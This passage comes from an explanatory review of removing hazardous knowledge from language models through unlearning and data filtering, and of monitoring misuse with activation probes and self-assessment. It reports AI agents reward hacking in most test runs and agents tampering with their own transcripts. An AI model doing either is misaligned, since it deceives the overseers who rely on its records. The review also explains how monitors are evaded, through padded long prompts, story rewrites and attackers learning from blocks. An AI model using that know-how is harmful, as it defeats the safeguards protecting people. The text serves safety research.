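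No novice model exists to copy, so ELM derives one from the original. It runs a hazardous text through the model three times: with no introduction, with an introduction attributing the text to an expert on bioweapons, and with one attributing it to a novice. It then calculates a new target for each next word:

target probability ∝ original probability × (probability for a novice ÷ probability for an expert)^η

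Here η controls the strength of the change. Suppose the next word is either a technical term or a vague one, with original probabilities of 60% and 40%. The probabilities are 70% and 30% for an expert, and 10% and 90% for a novice. With η = 1, the technical term gets 0.6 × 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.086 and the vague one gets 0.4 × 0.9/0.3 = 1.2. Rescaling the two to add up to 100% lowers the technical term's probability from the original 60% to about 7%.

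Training moves the model towards these targets on hazardous text and keeps its original predictions on other text. Smaller models also need a third loss that rewards fluent writing, while the 32- and 70-billion-weight models did without it. The table combines results from Li and colleagues, in the first three rows, with those from Gandikota and colleagues:

| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
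|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 64.4% → 29.7% | 44.3% → 27.2% | 58.5% → 56.6% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 71.3% → 46.2% | 46.7% → 31.9% | 63.7% → 56.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | ELM | 71.3% → 32.2% | 46.7% → 27.2% | 63.7% → 61.6% |
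| Qwen2.5-32B | ELM | 82.7% → 32.7% | 61.8% → 27.5% | 80.8% → 78.8% |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU score about equally, but the model's text is more natural after ELM. Its text on the forgotten subject had a perplexity of 10.9, compared with 24.8 after RMU and 6.0 for the original model (lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to a separate language model). On Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU did much worse. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the answers after ELM are fluent but sometimes make little sense, that ELM also weakens closely related knowledge, and that they tested it only in English.

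### Filtering the training data

In 2024, it looked possible to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a finished model with little damage to the rest of the model. But both methods start from a model that has already learned the subject. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether it is safer never to teach the model the subject.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text. They built their blocklist by having a language model extract technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need any further check. The stricter filter simply discarded the rest, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main training stage. The milder one passed them to the classifier, which rescued many harmless ones. Training has a main stage and a shorter final stage with more specialised text,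 so there were four combinations:

| Main stage | Final stage | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze test. Their multiple-choice scores stayed above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because models can still use shortcuts in the answer options. The models were weak even for 2025, since the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology test.

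The researchers also tried to teach the model false biology by training it on papers that another model had rewritten to contain errors. This had no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

Discarding whole documents wastes harmless text and misses stray passages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 model that learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and the strongest version of the method replaced each one with a blank that the model never had to predict. To get the classifier's training examples, they used a tool that splits a larger model's activations into thousands of features, about 600 of which responded to medical content.

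Filtering became more effective as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In response to a health question, one generated the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

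After identical refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and refused few others. This is evidence against the worry that a model might need to understand a subject to refuse questions about it. However, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour. It suggests that a model can be rude without any specialised knowledge, whereas precise scientific facts come from relatively few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says filtering is more effective for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours, and adds that screening huge datasets is expensive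 and error-prone.

Other subjects are harder to separate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) questions whether a filter can remove offensive hacking and leave defensive security, which uses much the same skills. It also raises the question of whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters. Rathi and Radford's results are encouraging on this point, but their largest model is tiny by current standards. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. It is still unclear whether the findings from language models apply to biological models.

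### How removal holds up under further training

The open-weights argument for removal holds only if the knowledge stays removed when someone tries to restore it. By 2025 it was clear that methods applied to finished models often fail to ensure this. *Deep Ignorance* reports that further training could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps, and sometimes far fewer, probably because these methods change how a model uses its knowledge but leave much of that knowledge in the weights.

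Their filtered models resisted much longer than models protected by circuit breaking, and still did so substantially through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers. Circuit breaking, a relative of RMU, turns the activations on hazardous text at right angles to their original direction. It lost its effect quickly even when the researchers trained on harmless Wikipedia text, so a company adapting the model to its own documents could undo the safeguard by accident. Training on the Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores.

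The team doesn't consider 300 million tokens a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training data to be the bigger obstacle, because collecting expert text on a dangerous subject takes money and expertise.

Rathi and Radford compared methods by how much medical text a model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, but a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. The RMU model started out much worse but caught up almost immediately.

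In November 2026 Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to predict text better. Once every 50 steps, their method takes a step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter has removed, so the model gets worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text each model then needed to match an unfiltered one:

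| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

For the larger models, relearning took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after document filtering alone, and the advantage of suppression grew with model size. But a 20-fold increase is still small, and by the end of the longest tests the suppressed models were no better than token-filtered ones at resisting medical questions.

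The first row also makes filtering look much weaker than *Deep Ignorance* does, since a hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel. But the first study measured how well a model predicts medical articles. Matching a small unfiltered model at that is a low bar, and some of the gap may come from the style of the articles. *Deep Ignorance* used expert questions about a narrow field, which require particular facts. Neither result shows how long a large, capable model would resist a determined effort to restore the knowledge.

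*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) also tries to make edits to finished models more durable. Existing methods edit a model's inner layers and ignore its token embeddings, the lists of numbers it starts with for each token, which also hold knowledge. The researchers split the embeddings into features, found those tied to the unwanted concept and subtracted them, changing at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. They tested this on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. After RMU alone, Llama-3.1-8B answered 23% of four-option questions about a concept correctly, no better than guessing. Brief retraining on related paragraphs brought accuracy back up to between 70% and 76% with earlier methods, but only to 35% when the new embedding edit was combined with an edit to the inner layers. None of these concepts was weapons biology, but the result suggests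 that earlier edits were fragile partly because they left the embeddings unchanged.

### How removal holds up under compression

Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. To save memory, people who run language models often round each weight to one of 16 levels, called 4-bit quantization. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested six unlearning methods before and after this rounding. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest gap between neighbouring levels is about 0.00084, but an unlearning method that spreads its changes over all 8 billion weights may move each one by only about 0.000001. Rounding therefore gives most weights the same levels they would have had without unlearning.

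In models that had really forgotten the material, compression restored some accuracy on hazardous biology. The paper reports a rebound of up to 5 percentage points in one place and 6 to 7 in another. Most of the methods whose effects survived compression had barely changed the model, lowering that accuracy by 1.6 points on average. The six methods did not include RMU or ELM. The argument doesn't apply to filtering, because a filtered model contains no small edit for rounding to undo.

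The group's own method, MANSU, finds the layers most responsible for the hazardous answers and changes only about 3% of the weights. It then enlarges any change that is too small to survive rounding. On Llama-3.1-8B, compression lowered the hazardous score by a further 4 points, and the MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original. MANSU guarantees that its changes survive rounding, but not that they survive deliberate retraining.

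### Whether to call this unlearning

The computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015, and privacy rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation motivated most of the early research. If someone asks a company to delete their data, the company should also remove the data's influence on any model it has trained. The ideal result is

unlearned model ≈ model retrained on all the original data except the deleted part

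Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that make a model resemble one retrained without the data. They class RMU as "obfuscation" because it makes a model unreliable on certain inputs without producing that resemblance, and they describe WMDP as a test of suppressed capability. They also argue that "forget how to make weapons" is a policy that doesn't identify any set of documents, so someone has to decide how much ordinary chemistry it covers. In their view, a falling score proves little, since a model that refused to answer anything would also score lower.

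In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) accept the distinction but use the word "unlearning" the other way round. They call removing particular examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that the examples represent. Suppose a model was trained on 100 articles about a virus and its developer wants to remove three of them. After untraining, the model would keep what it learned about the virus from the other 97, whereas after unlearning it would behave as if it had been trained on none of the 100.

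On either definition, the standard of comparison is a model that never saw the material. Filtering produces such a model, to the extent that the filter catches everything. RMU's results look different, because its models produce huge activations on virology text, which would not be expected from a model that had never read any. A score of exactly 25% is also the wrong goal. Filtered models, trained without the hazardous papers, still got 34% to 37% of the stricter multiple-choice questions right, so a method that pushes a model down to 25% may be teaching it to avoid correct answers.

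When a developer claims for safety reasons that its model has "unlearned" dangerous biology, readers can't tell from that word alone whether the model no longer has the knowledge or only no longer shows it in its outputs.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone provides it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers, asking each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. This limitation matters more now that models commonly search the web while answering.

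Circuit breaking is fragile, but it was useful here because it disrupts the model's handling of the whole subject, including text about it in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking added often failed to give answers even when the prompt contained them. But no defence in the study held when the testers both trained the model further and supplied text in the prompt.

The researchers suggest that this gap may be less serious than it looks, because someone who can find the right papers for the model can also read them without it, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker if the model is much better than its user at combining the papers' contents. The gap can even be useful for a closed model, because a company could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a library of sensitive papers.

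## The case for keeping the concept and monitoring it with probes

A company that runs its model on its own servers can leave sensitive knowledge in place, watch how people use it, and step in when a conversation turns harmful. Supporters of monitoring see good reasons not to remove anything while the company has this control, which it loses once the weights are public.

Much sensitive knowledge has legitimate uses, and cybersecurity is the clearest example. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) treats patching software as always harmless, deploying a worm as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. A model that knew nothing about scanning could not help defenders scan the networks they protect. Defenders and attackers differ in their targets and purposes, which appear only in the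 conversation.

Probes also add little computation because they use activations that the model has already computed. On Llama-3-8B, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs about 8 billion, so the probe adds roughly one part in two million. By contrast, a second language model that reads every conversation can double the cost of the service if it is as capable as the model it monitors, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

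Finally, a probe can give a warning when a concept left in the model becomes active. The probe's reading doesn't prove that the model is acting on the concept, but it can justify a closer look, and auditors can examine stored readings. The model's written reasoning can also give a warning, but it is easier to manipulate. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) points out that some of the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

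### From activations to an alarm

Developers building a monitor first choose a layer to probe. The Gemini team used a middle layer. Alfano and colleagues compared probe designs at layers 23, 26 and 30 of their model, and their final probe reads the activations entering layer 26.

The probe then gives every token a score. For a linear probe, the score is the weighted sum described earlier, before squeezing, so a positive score points to harm and a negative one to its absence. A conversation can have a million tokens, so the monitor also needs a way to combine the scores, which is called pooling.

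Suppose a harmful request has ten tokens that each score +5, and every harmless token scores −1. If the request comes with ten harmless tokens, the average score is +2 and the monitor raises an alarm. If someone pastes the same request into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to almost exactly −1 and the monitor doesn't raise one.

Taking the highest score instead would give +5 in both cases, but a single odd token could then trigger an alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring +5, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. One compromise is to take the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. A single odd token then gives (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4, while the real request still gives +5.

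The threshold for an alarm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The Gemini team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) ÷ sum of weights

False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are, and that a service would soon lose ordinary users if it kept interrupting them.

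The developer must also decide whether the probe can stop an answer or only observe it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software from the company Wrynx that supports both. A blocking probe can end a request before the model produces the next token. By default the model waits for the probe to finish, but the developer can set a time limit, such as 250 milliseconds, and choose what happens if the probe misses it. Letting the answer continue makes sense for a quality check, but stopping it is safer for a dangerous subject. Popular serving software processes many users' requests together, so waiting for one probe can delay all of them. An observing probe doesn't cause this delay, but by default it discards the oldest unread activations when it falls behind.

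### Base rates and the second stage

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Take a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 90 harmful conversations and also flags 1% of 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. In general,

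share of alarms that are genuine = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of conversations that are harmful), r is the share of harmful conversations the probe catches, and f is the share of harmless ones it flags.

If the company blocked every flagged conversation, it would turn away 111 innocent users for each guilty one. So it passes the flagged conversations to a stronger and more expensive classifier, usually a language model with written instructions. Suppose this classifier keeps 95% of the genuine alarms and 1% of the false ones:

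| Stage | Conversations read | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Stronger classifier | 10,089 | 86 | 100 | 46% |

The expensive classifier processes only about 1% of the traffic, and human reviewers check 186 cases instead of 10,089. But the ten harmful conversations the probe missed never reach the classifier, which is a reason to set the probe's threshold low.

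The example also assumes, optimistically, that the classifier clears 99% of the probe's false alarms. The harmless conversations that set off a probe are likely to be confusing ones, such as a security engineer asking how an attack worked, and the classifier may misclassify them too. If it cleared only 90% of the false alarms, 1,000 would remain alongside the 86 genuine alarms, and only 8% of the remaining alarms would be genuine.

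AI companies already use such stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with five successive stages: activation probes, a model that reviews the flagged activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team published the most complete account so far of preparing probes for a commercial model. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran the probes only on what users sent, not on the model's answers.

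The team trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, and tested them on material that differed from the training data. Some test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. In the harmful ones, the attack request came at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

Probes with standard pooling failed on the long attacks. One that averaged its token scores missed 99% of them, and an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%. This extra weight is not enough when harmless tokens vastly outnumber harmful ones. If ten harmful tokens each had 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, they would still make up only about 1% of the total weight among 900,000 harmless tokens.

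The team's first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with the highest score. When they applied this rule to an already trained attention probe, the probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. For further tests, they selected a design that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Although trained only on short text, this probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

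| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest score | 1.88% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 21.93% |
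| Attention probe with windows (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

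Training directly on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the two the team selected both used a form of MultiMax.

Flash and Pro have slightly lower errors than the best probes in these results, although the paper describes those probes as better than language models. A safer claim is that the probes come close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The selected probe flagged 7% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity, compared with 14% for Flash, but it missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages, compared with 14% for Flash.

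The selected probe's results on short prompts were close to those in the base-rate example. It caught 91% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, or 7,000 in every million. The team therefore combined it with a language model, using two thresholds. Prompts scoring below the lower threshold went through, those above the upper one counted as attacks, and the rest went to the language model. With Flash as the second stage, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Error was lowest when Flash read about 8% of prompts, though the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped.

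Neither kind of classifier reliably caught disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a natural part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks and Flash missed 21%. The team acknowledges that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has still put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini.

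### A probe for long sessions with agents

The Gemini probes check what a user asks for, but an AI agent may work for hours after a request, and harm can begin partway through. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI introduced the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors the user's requests and the actions of Beam, the company's 501-billion-weight model.

Their probe keeps a running memory instead of pooling separate scores. For each token it takes these steps:

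1. Take the 5,120 activations entering layer 26 and compress them to 64 numbers.
2. Use these to update a memory of 128 numbers, which carries information from everything earlier in the session.
3. Compute a harm score from the memory.

This lets an early clue affect the score much later without the probe reprocessing the session. The probe has about 350,000 weights.

The labels are also more detailed than usual. A language model split each session into chunks, such as a single request, action or explanation, and used a fixed series of policy questions to label each chunk harmful or harmless. It left chunks unlabelled when the answers were inconclusive. This produced about a million labelled chunks from 52,387 sessions, which included real use, material from outside suppliers, and attacks staged by another AI agent.

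When the group trained otherwise identical probes with only one label per session, the score for locating harmful requests fell from 0.90 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These probes were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm.

The next table compares the probe with three language models that read the text. The group set each threshold so that at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set would raise an alarm:

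| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The headline result, 93.1% for the probe against 72.7% for Kimi K3, is for finding the harmful part of a session. But the probe also flagged more harmless chunks, and the two monitors were almost equally good at identifying harmful sessions. The probe had another advantage, because the same labelling process produced both its training data and the test. It could learn how that process separates attack from defence, while the language models had only a written policy.

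Some of the probe's apparent false alarms may be correct detections. In sessions that contained harm, the probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of these flagged chunks, many seemed harmful.

The monitor's false alarm rate depends heavily on what users are doing. At the same threshold, it flagged 6.9% of harmless sessions from real deployments but 2.5% of those from the staged attacks. In a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, it flagged 0.56%, which would still mean 5,600 false alarms per million sessions. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of the same collection, although it judged whole sessions rather than monitoring every token.

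A late alarm may not prevent the harm. In 66% of 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful chunk. It raised its first alarm later in 28% and never raised one in 6%.

The group also replayed attacks that an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts succeeded, and adding it reduced the share that succeeded without being flagged by the end of the answer to 0.56%. For 16 of 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker had never faced the probe, so these results don't show how well the probe would withstand someone trying to evade it.

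In practice, monitoring slows the model more than one would expect from the amount of arithmetic involved. With 64 simultaneous users and the model running on four processors, running a probe on a fifth processor reduced the model's output per second by 0.6%. Running the probe on one of the model's four processors instead reduced output by 4.8% and lengthened the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

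### Probes for reward hacking

Probes can also monitor for misbehaviour that no user requested. In September 2026 Goodfire published work on detecting reward hacking. Goodfire sells monitors of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

The company ran three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests of AI agents, and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. It defined reward hacking broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

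Goodfire built the monitor from simple artificial code examples by taking the difference between average activations, the same method used for the gender direction. It then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that produced the highest readings. One was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by using a faint signal to hide the information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the code examples, which suggests the direction represents something general about gaming a measure.

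The passages with the highest readings are not enough to support Goodfire's conclusion that models "know" when they are reward hacking, because such passages show little about what a moderate reading means. On the similar "task badness" direction that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found, honest runs often reached the same readings as runs with cheating.

Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and that the probes work well on data they weren't trained on. It proposes using the probes during training to pause a run while the cheating is under way, or to find tasks that reward cheating so developers can fix them.

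Base rates are much less of a problem here than in the search for rare attackers. If 500 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a probe that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 450 correct alarms and 5 false ones. With so many alarms to handle, finding the faulty tasks may be more useful than reviewing individual runs.

### Asking the model instead of reading its activations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) describes a different way to reuse work the model has already done. After each answer, Claude receives a short hidden instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether it refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

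This takes little extra computation because the server still has the model's stored computations for the whole conversation (the KV cache). Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens, whereas a separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article, puts the extra computation at less than 2%.

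With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-alarm rate. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so harm that both systems fail to detect doesn't count as a miss. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the share caught at the same false-alarm rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

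Self-assessment also seems to need less preparation for new kinds of harm. A probe such as the one for Beam has a fixed policy, so it needs new training data to cover another subject. According to the Chinese article, Claude still caught more than 80% of fraud cases when Anthropic left all fraud examples out of the self-assessment training.

Monitoring with probes works less well for blocking attacks as they happen. According to the same article, blocking flagged conversations immediately reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from a block which wording to change. Anthropic therefore lets the conversation continue and groups the flags by customer every night. Accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team.

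Grouping the flags also helps with base rates. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent customer with ten conversations would have only a 0.4% chance of two or more flags if false alarms were independent. But one customer's false alarms are likely to cluster, since a security firm, for example, asks similar questions every day. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

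The main objection to self-assessment is that the model is judging its own conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a prompt that persuaded the model to help may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A small separate classifier understands less, but the prompt hasn't already influenced it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model cannot get around by argument. A probe doesn't rely on the model's opinion, but it is only partly independent, because a prompt that changes how the model represents a request also changes what the probe reads.

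If a model can assess a finished conversation so well, the original activations may hold less unique information than supporters of probes hope. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by training monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a document. Some monitors used the model's original activations, while others used the activations the same model produced when given an altered version of the transcript, such as one reworded or pasted into a single message.

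The original computations gave the best results in every comparison, but they beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 in AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On Qwen3-14B, it was 0.96 with the original computations, 0.95 with the transcript pasted into one message and 0.88 with a paraphrase.

This weakens the idea that activations reveal much that a later reading of the transcript would miss, at least for behaviour of this kind. It doesn't affect the argument that probes save computation, since rereading a transcript means running the computation again. The original computations were notably more useful when rewording the prompt changed the model's behaviour, because the transcript's meaning alone was then not enough to establish what the model had done.

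## A middle position: keep the concept and neutralise its effect on the decision

A monitor can detect that a résumé screener represents an applicant's gender, but it doesn't stop gender from influencing the interview decision. Supporters of the middle position think erasure removes more than it needs to. They object to the concept's effect on the decision, so they would let the model keep the concept if something cancels that effect. Karvonen and Marks, for example, want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on interview recommendations, but accept that the model may still represent both.

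The main argument for keeping the concept comes from medicine. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that a model may reveal which group a patient belongs to even if it encodes only features that matter for its task. If a disease is more common in women, or looks different in them, the signs of the disease carry information about sex. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the model is unfair, and removing everything the probe could use may also remove some of the signs of disease.

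### Two fairness goals

Whether an intervention has cancelled an unfair effect depends on what counts as fair. One standard, demographic parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. Another, equalised odds, requires equal error rates, so qualified women should be as likely to get an interview as qualified men, and unqualified women as likely as unqualified men.

The goals conflict when the groups differ in how many members are qualified. Suppose 50 of 100 women are qualified and 30 of 100 men. A perfect screener interviews those 80 people. It makes no errors in either group, but it selects 50% of the women and 30% of the men. To interview 40 of each, it would have to turn away 10 qualified women and interview 10 unqualified men. A qualified woman would then have an 80% chance of an interview and a qualified man a 100% chance. In general, any screener with equal selection rates obeys

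error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ |share of women qualified − share of men qualified|

In the example, the two error rates are 10% each, which is the least the rule allows.

Equal selection rates and equal error rates call for different interventions. Full erasure gives women and men the same overall distribution of activations, which serves equal selection rates. LEACE serves a weaker version of that goal. For equal error rates, the activations need to match within each outcome, so that qualified women have the same distribution as qualified men, and unqualified women the same as unqualified men.

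Parikh and colleagues enforced both kinds of matching on five datasets of tables and two of chest X-rays. To sharpen the conflict, they removed half the positive examples from the group that had fewer. The results below are for Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, and for a Dutch benchmark:

| Dataset | Which activations they matched | Accuracy (AUROC) | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates |
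|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult | Across whole groups | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult | Within each outcome | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch | None | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch | Across whole groups | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch | Within each outcome | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Matching whole groups widened the gap in error rates on four of the five tabular datasets but narrowed it on both X-ray tasks. Matching groups within each outcome narrowed the gap in every case except one dataset that had very few people in one subgroup. None of the methods made the groups fully indistinguishable to a probe, so these results are for approximate matching.

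Matching within outcomes is weak in hiring because it needs a label for who is qualified. If that label records whom a company hired in the past, equal error rates will reproduce the company's old preferences. The method can also hide real differences. If women with a disease tend to be more severely ill than men with it, matching the two groups gives the same activations to patients who need different care.

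Two other methods shift activations, and their papers report the gap in true positive rates, which is half of the equal-error goal. *Representation Surgery* (2024) moves one group's activations so that their average and spread match the other group's. On the online biographies that Ravfogel and colleagues also used, this reduced the gender gap more than the alternatives but modestly lowered accuracy on professions. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) searches for an ideal distribution and moves both groups towards it. This narrowed the gap in every profession and often did better than LEACE or the earlier matching method.

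The screener could also meet a third standard by giving the same answer when only the name on a résumé changes. Parikh and colleagues distinguish this from both kinds of matching because it allows selection rates to differ when qualifications do. Karvonen and Marks measure bias this way, using pairs of otherwise identical résumés. In such a test the conflict disappears, since the "women" and the "men" have the same qualifications. A screener that always gives both copies the same answer has equal selection rates and equal error rates in the test, but it may have neither among real applicants, whose résumés differ.

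### Affine concept editing

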